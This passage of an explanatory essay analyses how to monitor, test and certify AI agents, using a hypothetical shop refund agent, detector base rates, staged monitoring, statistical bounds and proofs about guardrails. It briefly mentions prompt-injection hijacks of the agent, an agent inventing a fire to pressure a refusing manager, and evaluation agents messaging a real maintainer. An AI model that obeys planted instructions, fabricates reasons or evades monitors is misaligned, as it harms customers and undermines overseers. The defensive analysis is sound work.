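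ShieldAgent also outperformed earlier detectors on three existing benchmarks, which is some evidence that its approach works on unfamiliar agents. The results are weaker evidence that it works with unfamiliar tools, because web agents mostly click and type. A detector that has only processed browser sessions might do well or badly on calls to a payment system, so the shop would have to test it on those calls.

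The 90.1 percent can't be compared directly with LlamaFirewall's figures either, because it is the share of violations that a detector caught, while LlamaFirewall's figures are the share of attacks that still succeeded with a detector in place. A buyer also can't work out from a catch rate alone how many of the alarms will be real.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is unsafe, and a detector catches 95 percent of unsafe runs but also flags 1 percent of safe ones. In a million runs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unsafe runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Fewer than 1 percent of its 10,094 alarms would be real.

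In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are unsafe, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false alarm rate on safe runs, then

share of alarms that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same detector can look excellent or nearly useless depending on *p*:

| Unsafe runs | Caught, per million runs | False alarms, per million runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
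| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Many test sets resemble the bottom row, because developers need unsafe examples and collect about as many of them as safe ones. A shop on an ordinary day is closer to the top row. During a wave of fraud, it might move to the middle row, where half the alarms would be genuine even though the detector was the same.

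Summary scores can hide the problem. One common score is the share of unsafe runs caught multiplied by the share of safe runs not flagged. A coin flip scores 0.25 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector in the example scores 0.94.

The detector's scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs and gives the $340 refund a score of 0.99. On data where half the runs are unsafe, as in its training set, that score would mean a 99 percent chance that the run is unsafe, but when only one run in 10,000 is unsafe, the chance is about 1 percent.

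With 1,000 emails a day, the shop would take nearly three years to reach a million runs. Its staff would get about ten alarms a day, but a real one only every ten or eleven days. If each review costs $5 and each caught refund saves $340, the shop would spend about $50,500 on reviews over that period to save $32,300. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may also start dismissing alarms without reading them.

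The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. Few developers can measure a rate that low, because doing so requires tens of thousands of safe runs with reliable labels.

### Adding a second stage

A cheaper route is to check the alarms again. Let a language model with access to the policy and the orders read all 10,094 flagged runs. Assume that it confirms 90 percent of the real ones and 2 percent of the false ones:

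| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | $50,500 |
| Both stages | about 86 | about 200 | 30% | $1,430 |

Reviewers now have about 48 hours of reading instead of nearly 1,700. The second stage misses nine or ten of the 95 unsafe runs that the first stage caught. If reviewers recognise nine in ten of the unsafe runs they see, the whole system catches 77 of the original 100.

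The 2 percent figure is optimistic because it applies to harmless runs that the first stage has already flagged, which are the ones that look most like attacks. A customer's forwarded approval from Dana might mislead both stages for the same reason. If the second stage confirmed 20 percent of the false alarms, about 2,000 would reach the reviewers, and only 4 percent of the cases they reviewed would be real. The second stage helps most when it has information that the first lacked. For Dana's email, a lookup in the staff system would help more than having a larger model read the same text.

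AI companies already monitor agents in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Activation probes check the activity first, then a model reviews it, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond. A design like this runs the check that needs the least compute on the most traffic and uses the slow checks on only a small remainder.

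Neither stage helps find the five unsafe runs that the first one missed. If the shop read a random 1,000 of the nearly 990,000 unflagged runs, it would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one of them. OpenAI audits its current traffic, tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has people try to defeat them. The shop could do something similar by adding 50 staged hijacks to each month's emails, with payments switched off for those cases, and counting how many reach a reviewer. This would only show how well the system catches the hijacks that somebody thought to stage.

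### Blocking an action or flagging it afterwards

A blocking detector sits between the model and the tool. When the model proposes a refund, the scaffold waits for the detector's verdict and pays only if the detector raises no alarm. A flagging detector checks the record later and alerts someone if it finds a problem. Because it runs later, it has more time and can use the complete run, including the customer's response.

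As of March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents by having a model review their tool use and reasoning after a session ended and send suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Reviewing afterwards suits work that can be undone, such as a code change that has not yet gone into a product. It would not have protected the maintainer whom AISI's agents targeted in July, because the messages would have reached a real person before the review. AISI committed to three changes before it resumed its riskiest tests, one of which was to monitor evaluations while they run (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

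The choice depends mainly on whether the shop can reverse the action. If the agent writes a wrong note on an order, staff can correct it the next morning, so a flag is enough. An email containing a woman's new address can't be recalled once her former husband has read it, so a flag the next morning could at most prevent another leak. Refunds fall in between, since the shop can sometimes recover a payment from a customer it knows, but probably not from a fraudster who has closed the account.

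Blocking is expensive when a detector checks every step. Suppose the agent makes ten tool calls per email and the detector wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless calls. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one interruption is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

At 1,000 emails a day, nearly 100 honest customers would have to wait for a person. If the detector checks only the refund and the outgoing email, the share falls to about 2 percent, or 20 customers. Leaving the lookups unchecked adds little risk if the lookup tool can open only the file of the customer who sent the email. If it can open every file, the lookup may itself be a breach.

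The shop can also make some actions reversible for a while. It could collect refunds during the day and send them to the bank at midnight, which would give a slow judge and a reviewer several hours to stop a bad one. Customers would hardly notice this delay, but they would find delayed replies more annoying, so the shop might hold only emails to addresses not on file.

Flagging afterwards is still useful when the shop also uses a blocking detector. A weekly review across runs could reveal the customer with twelve cracked kettles. It could also reveal a harmful email that the blocking detector missed, in time for the shop to warn the person affected.

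### What the October 2026 US guidance asks

Two of the ten practices in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA concern detection. One is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the other is to validate and secure the monitors themselves. A monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, which looks to the operator the same as an agent doing nothing wrong.

Several of the preparatory practices determine whether an alarm leads to a response. The agencies ask organisations to route an agent's necessary network access through a monitored gateway, define indicators and severity scores for incidents in advance, and write a policy that sets a response for each kind of event, with software to enforce it automatically. They also want mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, and tests of all these controls before anyone depends on them. For the refund agent,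 the policy might be to refer a single blocked refund to a manager and to suspend the refund tool after three in an hour.

The guidance also covers near-misses, events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If a detector stops the agent's message about the invented fire before the manager reads it, the shop loses nothing but learns that its agent makes up reasons when a manager refuses. A shop that records only losses would have no record of this. An attacker caused the hijacked coffee machine refund, so the shop also needs its ordinary security procedures for that incident.

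All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A shop with four tools and a $200 limit would adopt only some of them. *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* summarises other advice from NSA and CISA that is closer to a shop's situation. That advice is to monitor and audit agents in operation, validate their outputs, and always keep a human in the loop. That person can't read 1,000 emails a day, so the detector's threshold determines which cases they see.

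Validating a monitor once is probably not enough. Taylor and colleagues report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as many of the properties that monitoring depends on weaken, some faster than AISI had expected. A catch rate of 95 percent therefore applies only to the detector and agent that were tested together. When the vendor replaces the model behind the refund agent, the shop has to run the staged hijacks again before quoting that figure for the new version.

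## How much testing a safety claim needs

The refund agent's certificate requires 95 percent confidence that the agent issues an unapproved refund in at most one in 1,000 runs where a customer asks for more than $200. If the certifier sees no violations, a short formula gives the number of runs needed to support this claim. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects nobody has yet observed.

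### The bound for a clean record

Suppose the agent breaks the rule with probability *p* on each run. The chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier wants the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, and the usual cut-off is a 5 percent chance of seeing such a record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in 3/*n* appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version for small trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/*n* to surgeons who have not yet had a particular adverse event, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

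After 5,000 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would fail 60 times a day. A claim of one failure in a million needs about three million clean runs. If a test run costs 10 cents and the shop receives 20 requests over $200 a day, the requirements grow like this:

| Claimed maximum rate | Clean runs needed | Cost of testing | Time for the shop to receive as many large requests |
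|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $30 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | 410 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | 410,000 years |

The certificate's claim can therefore be tested in 3,000 runs, but a good agent can fail the test by bad luck. An agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 runs has a 26 percent chance of at least one violation in 3,000 runs. The certifier could allow one violation and do about 4,750 runs instead, but must decide this before testing starts. Retakes also make it easier to pass by luck. An agent that breaks the rule exactly once in 1,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-run test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum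 acceptable results before the runs start.

A pass rate means little without the number of runs. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate under which an agent is approved if it passes at least 95 percent of its test scenarios. Each test suite in the pilot study had 30 scenarios, so an agent that passed 29 would be approved, although its true failure rate could be as high as 15 percent.

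Evaluators can also use a clean record to estimate the chance that a system will keep working without failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and then sees it work without failure for some time should expect only a 50 percent chance of another equally long period without failure. More generally, after *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about *n*/(*n* + *m*). With 5,000 clean test runs, the agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of completing its first day without a failure. The exact figure depends on how one represents having no opinion, but other reasonable choices don't change it much.

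### Four assumptions behind the bound

The 3/*n* bound holds if the runs are independent, the test cases are drawn from the same distribution as real cases, the agent stays the same, and the grader makes no mistakes. All four assumptions can fail when the system being tested is an agent.

Suppose a tester runs an agent on 500 emails, ten times each. If the result depends entirely on the email, the 5,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 500 runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.06 to 0.6 percent. If the result depends only partly on the email, the limit is between the two. Runs are also dependent if agents share a memory or can leave each other messages.

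Test emails no longer represent the real ones if the agent can recognise them. Even small differences in wording can matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The agent changes when the shop repairs it, just as it does when the vendor replaces its model. If run 4,000 reveals a violation and the shop rewrites the agent's instructions, the 3,999 clean runs were tests of the earlier version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

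Random grading errors raise the upper bound on the violation rate only modestly. If the grader misses one violation in five at random, the bound after 5,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.06 to 0.075 percent. But a grader that checks each refund separately misses every $340 refund paid as two refunds of $170, so the clean record sets no bound on the rate of that kind of violation.

### When the mix of cases changes

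An agent's overall failure rate can rise even if it handles every kind of case exactly as well as before. Suppose 99 percent of its cases are routine and it fails on 0.01 percent of them. The other 1 percent are unusual, such as claims about a recalled product, and it fails on 5 percent of those. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%.

Then a manufacturer recalls a popular coffee machine, and unusual cases rise to 20 percent:

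0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1%.

At 100,000 tasks a day, failures would rise from 60 to about 1,000.

A random sample of 5,000 cases from before the recall would contain about 50 unusual ones. The tester would expect two or three failures among them, too few for a good estimate of their failure rate. In stratified testing, the tester decides how many cases of each kind to run. With 2,500 routine and 2,500 unusual cases, the tester would expect about 125 failures among the unusual ones and could estimate the overall failure rate for any mix of the two kinds.

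If the agent passed all 5,000 of these runs, the limit for each group would be 3/2,500, or 0.12 percent. This is twice the limit from a simple random sample of the same size, but it holds for any mix of the two groups. A shop that expects its customers' requests to change should probably prefer this limit.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar use of the 3/*n* rule in drug safety, where researchers apply it separately to age and gender groups. But combining the limits from many groups makes the overall limit more pessimistic. If five equally common groups have 1,000 clean runs each, every group has a limit of 0.3 percent, and so does their average. Treating the same 5,000 runs as one sample gives a limit of 0.06 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this compounding pessimism as a shortcoming of the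 rule. Stratified testing also can't protect the shop from a kind of case that nobody thought to create a group for.

### Attackers try again and choose the worst case

If an attack has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A fraudster can send 100 emails about a broken kettle, where an honest customer usually sends one. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22 percent over 25 attempts and 63 percent over 100.

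Real attempts are not fully independent. CAISI's attack success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent over 25 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent 57 percent chance of working, the rate would have reached nearly 100 percent, so some attacks must have been much more likely to work than others.

An average success rate also hides how often the best attack works. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different planted sentences once each and ten of them work. Every sentence might work 1 percent of the time, or ten might work every time and the rest never. In the second case, a fraudster who finds one of the ten can hijack the agent whenever he likes. The tester should therefore repeat the successful attacks and report how often the best one works, along with the average.

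If 5,000 attacks all fail, the 3/*n* bound on the success rate applies to further attacks drawn from the same source, but not to a cleverer attack that nobody has tried.

Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss when it tries each request only once. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get past the models' refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 percent produced at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

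A model judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The general pattern is believable, but some of the increase could come from the judge's errors.

### Measuring consistency over repeated runs

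Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or unpredictably on all of them. One agent might succeed 90 percent of the time on every task, and another might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Both average 90 percent, but the chance that five runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks, is 59 percent for the first agent and 90 percent for the second. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure, called pass^k for *k* runs. It also examines three possible sources of inconsistency: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run.

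The shop can do more about the second agent, because it can find the tasks that always fail and send them to staff.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured consistency for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. Its score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. All the models had low consistency. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

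The newest models broke rules much less often. In the customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm in 1 percent of cases behind good behavior in the other 99 percent.

These tests were too small to measure rare violations. The customer-service part had 26 tasks, run five times each, so each model did 130 ordinary runs. Even if a model had no violations in those runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 2 percent if the runs were independent, or about 11 percent if the result depended entirely on the task.

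### The classic argument against testing for extreme reliability

Aviation engineers did the same arithmetic decades ago, for far stricter requirements. A common target for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

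Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the testing time enough. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six experimental programs and found that removing the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of operation.

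The argument is strongest for systems such as flight controls, which process many inputs a second and which a tester can't easily run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. A system that receives one input a day could reach their target in about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second.

The refund agent is closer to this exception. If a run takes a minute and the tester can run 1,000 copies at once, three million runs take about two days. The tester can support a claim of at most one failure in a million runs for $300,000, but a claim of one in a billion would cost $300 million.

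Running a test many times doesn't make the test realistic or the grader correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing possible. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the grader can be trusted. Suppose a certifier has three million clean runs but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the grader misses a fault that occurs in one run in 100. That doubt, which more runs with the same grader wouldn't reduce, by itself adds 1 in 10,000 to the failure rate the certifier should expect. This is a hundred times the one in a million that the runs seem to support.

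In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue for treating doubts about dependability claims formally. They expect expert judgment to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the assessors know.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the numerical limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they reject the limits of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that others have attributed to them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably impractical in many others.

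Engineers can also reduce how much reliability they need from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs higher reliability must have separate protections. If the refund tool caps payments, the shop needs less evidence about how the model behaves.

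### Using evidence from before the test

A certifier may have evidence about the refund agent beyond its test results, such as the record of an earlier version. In Bayesian statistics, the certifier expresses that evidence as a prior, a starting belief about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. If the certifier judges the earlier record equivalent to 10,000 clean runs, another 5,000 clean runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 3/15,000, or 0.02 percent, compared with 0.06 percent from the 5,000 runs alone.

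Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using prior information openly because "it is better to be candid than conservative". They warn that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. For example, if a shop's test gives an upper limit of 60 failures a day and the shop hires enough staff to handle that many, it may pay for people it doesn't need.

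The 10,000 is hard to justify because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. OpenAI's models behaved differently from one another in AISI's simulations, so a close relationship between versions of an agent is weak evidence that they will behave similarly.

A developer's good record is only modest evidence that its next agent will be safe. If a vendor's ten previous agents all met their safety targets and the certifier has no other information, the next one has an 11/12 chance, or about 92 percent, of meeting its target. A conclusion about safety can also rest almost entirely on what the observer believed before testing. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it almost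 that chance before the test began.

### Forecasting failures from their probabilities

A clean run shows only that the agent didn't fail that time. If the tester repeats each email many times, some may turn out to cause a violation once in 200 runs and others once in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to predict failures in a much larger deployment:

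1. They estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its output.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. They extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be among, say, 90,000.

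The chance of at least one bad output over the whole deployment is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), with one factor for each query. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem is likely to appear, but too imprecise to certify a risk of 1 in 1,000. Across the misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 percent of cases. It was tested only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, with queries from the same source and no attackers who adapt. The tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show that the method works for agents using tools.

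Estimating each probability by brute-force sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need less because they use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, which they make by adding a pattern associated with harmful answers to the model's internal activity. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

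Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model was on average a thousandth as likely to give those 50 answers. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Estimates made this way matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and the tests used written answers. Over a long trajectory, the differences between the two models multiply at every step, which could make the correction very unstable.

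### Records from deployment

Real use provides cases in the right mix and in large numbers. An agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day reaches three million in a month. The shop's agent needs about five months to receive 3,000 requests over $200.

The weak point is counting the failures. For the $200 rule, the shop can compare the payment log with the staff's own record of approvals, so it should catch nearly every violation. It has no such record for leaked addresses, and complaints are a poor substitute because a customer may never learn that the agent sent hers to a stranger. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, which doctors and patients may not report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

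Gathering evidence this way also exposes customers to the failures, so the shop should expand the agent's work gradually. After 3,000 clean test runs, it could let the agent handle the next 3,000 large requests with a person checking each payment before it goes out. If those are also clean, the limit falls to 0.05 percent and the shop could start checking only a sample. If the vendor replaces the model during those months, the shop has to decide how much of the old record to count, and it would be most cautious to count none of it.

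## What can and cannot be proved about an agent

No number of clean runs can bring the upper limit on the refund agent's failure rate down to zero. A proof could rule out failure for every possible email, including ones nobody has thought of. Two recent papers use results in logic to argue that such proofs are impossible for AI systems in general, but engineers have been proving narrower claims about agents by using ordinary software to restrict what the agents can do.

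### Why no rulebook covers every safe program

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a receipt, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that breaks the rules, the receipt can be a number of steps, because anyone who doubts the verdict can run the program for that many steps and see the violation.

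Suppose the refund agent wrote a program for each batch of claims, and the shop's rule was that no program may ever make an unapproved payment. The argument then goes like this:

1. Take any other program, M, and ask whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program.
2. Write a new program that runs M privately and makes an unapproved payment if M finishes.
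3. The new program obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever.
4. Suppose the rulebook had a receipt for every safe program. The gatekeeper could then run M and search for a receipt at the same time. Either M would finish or a receipt would turn up, so the gatekeeper would always find out whether M finishes.
5. Turing's result rules this out, so some safe programs have no receipt.

A rule might forbid a program from making a certain payment. If the program makes the payment, the log of the run proves the violation. If it has run for a thousand steps without making the payment, the log doesn't show whether it will make it later. An evaluator with no time limit can therefore confirm every violation, but can't confirm compliance for every program that complies.

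Whether an agent is safe can depend on an open problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for an exception, and pays out if it finds one, is safe only if the conjecture is true. Nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of practical length.

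Adding more axioms to a proof system doesn't enable it to certify every safe program. For any system that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a program that searches for a proof of its own safety and does something unsafe if it finds one. If the system contained such a proof, it would have certified an unsafe program. The program therefore searches forever without finding a proof, so it is safe but the system can't certify it. It needs to be only slightly longer than the code that checks the proofs.

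Some duties are even harder to verify, such as eventually answering every customer. Nobody can confirm this for every program that does it, because the answers given so far are no evidence about the next customer. Nobody can confirm every failure either, since a customer who is still waiting might get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves the same about keeping a secret, which here means publishing the same output whatever the secret is.

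Proofs about particular programs are still possible. A program without a payment instruction can't pay anybody, and the gatekeeper can establish this by reading the code. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that give a verdict only on firm evidence settled the safety question for 98.2 percent of them.

### What a time limit changes

A shop would normally stop any program that ran for too long. If the limit is *T* steps, anyone can find out whether a program makes an unapproved payment by running it in a sandbox for *T* steps. A checker that reads the code and gives its verdict much faster must be wrong about some programs or give no verdict on them. This is because someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The program has time to do this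 because the checker finishes well before *T* steps.

A real computer has limited memory, so in principle somebody could check everything it might do. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states, and a checker that is always right may need roughly that many steps.

Programs that defeat short tests seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6 percent of them were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Even with extra time, the test for keeping secrets still wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs, because each program's two runs published the same endless output at different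 speeds.

Random programs are a poor model of what an AI agent writes, and a worse one of what a fraudster writes. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the theorem describes the worst case, gives no probability of harm, and doesn't show that deployed agents fail. The theorem also treats the forbidden act as one specified operation, but an assessor often has to work out whether an action was harmful.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the refund agent as the shop built it, because the agent proposes one tool call at a time and the scaffold can stop it after a set number of steps. But even if the scaffold limits the length of emails, which makes the number of possible emails finite, there are still far too many to test the agent on all of them.

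### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends this result to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to block harmful prompts. Vassilev works at NIST, and the paper was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of programs. A short program can print a million copies of the letter "a". A million random letters usually have no such short description, so any program that prints them has to be about as long as the letters themselves. The proof runs as follows:

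1. Consider all the prompts that a given policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*".
3. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
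4. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
5. This program stays short, because *n* is the only part of it that changes and writing *n* down takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large *n*, a program shorter than *n* would output a prompt that no such program can output.
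6. This is a contradiction, so no checker can verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" doesn't follow from the proof. The unverifiable statement is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. The policy also blocks every prompt in the proof, because step 1 defines the set that way.

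The proof does not reach its conclusion because it neither identifies a prompt that is harmful by some standard other than the filter's own verdict nor gives a reason why the filter must let it through. For example, a filter that refuses everything blocks infinitely many prompts, all six steps apply to it, and no checker can verify the statements about program length, but no prompt gets past it.

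Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has the additional problem that the statement in step 2 is false if programs of length *n* or less can output every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but a correct checker shouldn't verify a false statement.

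One could repair the argument by requiring the filter to let harmless prompts through. A prompt could tell an agent with unlimited time to run program M and leak a customer's record if M finishes. The prompt is harmful only if M finishes, so by Turing's result no filter that always gives an answer can classify all such prompts correctly. But this is much the same as Pérez-Acle's theorem, and a filter could still block every harmful prompt by also refusing some harmless ones.

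NIST presented the paper in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. It concluded from this that organisations should keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails against them, and should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

NIST's advice is good, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. The success of CAISI's new attacks and of the participants in Gray Swan's contests is reason enough to keep looking for attacks. Even a valid theorem would add little, because it would show only that a successful prompt exists. NIST's advice depends on whether an attacker could find that prompt in an afternoon or would need a million years, which is an empirical question.

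### Certifying some cases and referring the rest

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly to be useful. Pérez-Acle distinguishes what it must admit from what it may admit. Let *O* be everything the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, *P* everything the rules permit, and *A* everything it actually admits. It meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that *A* contains all of *O* and lies entirely within *P*. The admission theorem states that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some such *A* exists whose membership a program can always decide. The proof is short. If the gatekeeper works, the cases it admits form such a set. If such a set exists, the gatekeeper can run the program that decides membership and admit whatever belongs.

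For refunds, the three sets might look like this:

| Set | Refunds in it |
|---|---|
| *O*, must go through | Refunds totalling up to $200 on the customer's own order, within 30 days of delivery and within the price paid |
| *A*, the software lets through | All of those, plus larger ones with an approval in the staff system |
| *P*, the policy permits | All of those, plus larger ones that a manager approved by phone |

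If Dana approves a $340 refund by phone, the software finds no record of the approval and refers the case to staff. The customer waits a little longer, but nobody breaks a rule. The shop therefore doesn't have to write code that recognises every permitted refund.

Engineers already build systems that accept only programs proved safe. The Linux operating system can load small extension programs into its core, and a verifier rejects any it cannot prove safe. In another technique, called proof-carrying code, each program comes with a safety proof that the receiving computer checks.

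A simple check, however, rejects many acceptable cases. Pérez-Acle measured this on complete sets of very small programs. A check that admitted only programs without the forbidden act never let a bad one through, but it admitted just 71.9 percent of the acceptable programs with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. A more careful check would admit more of the acceptable programs.

Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can confirm it. For example, a shop could require a recorded approval for each large refund before the payment goes out. The record would show whether that refund complied, and the software could check for the approval at the time of payment.

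### Permission rules on tool calls

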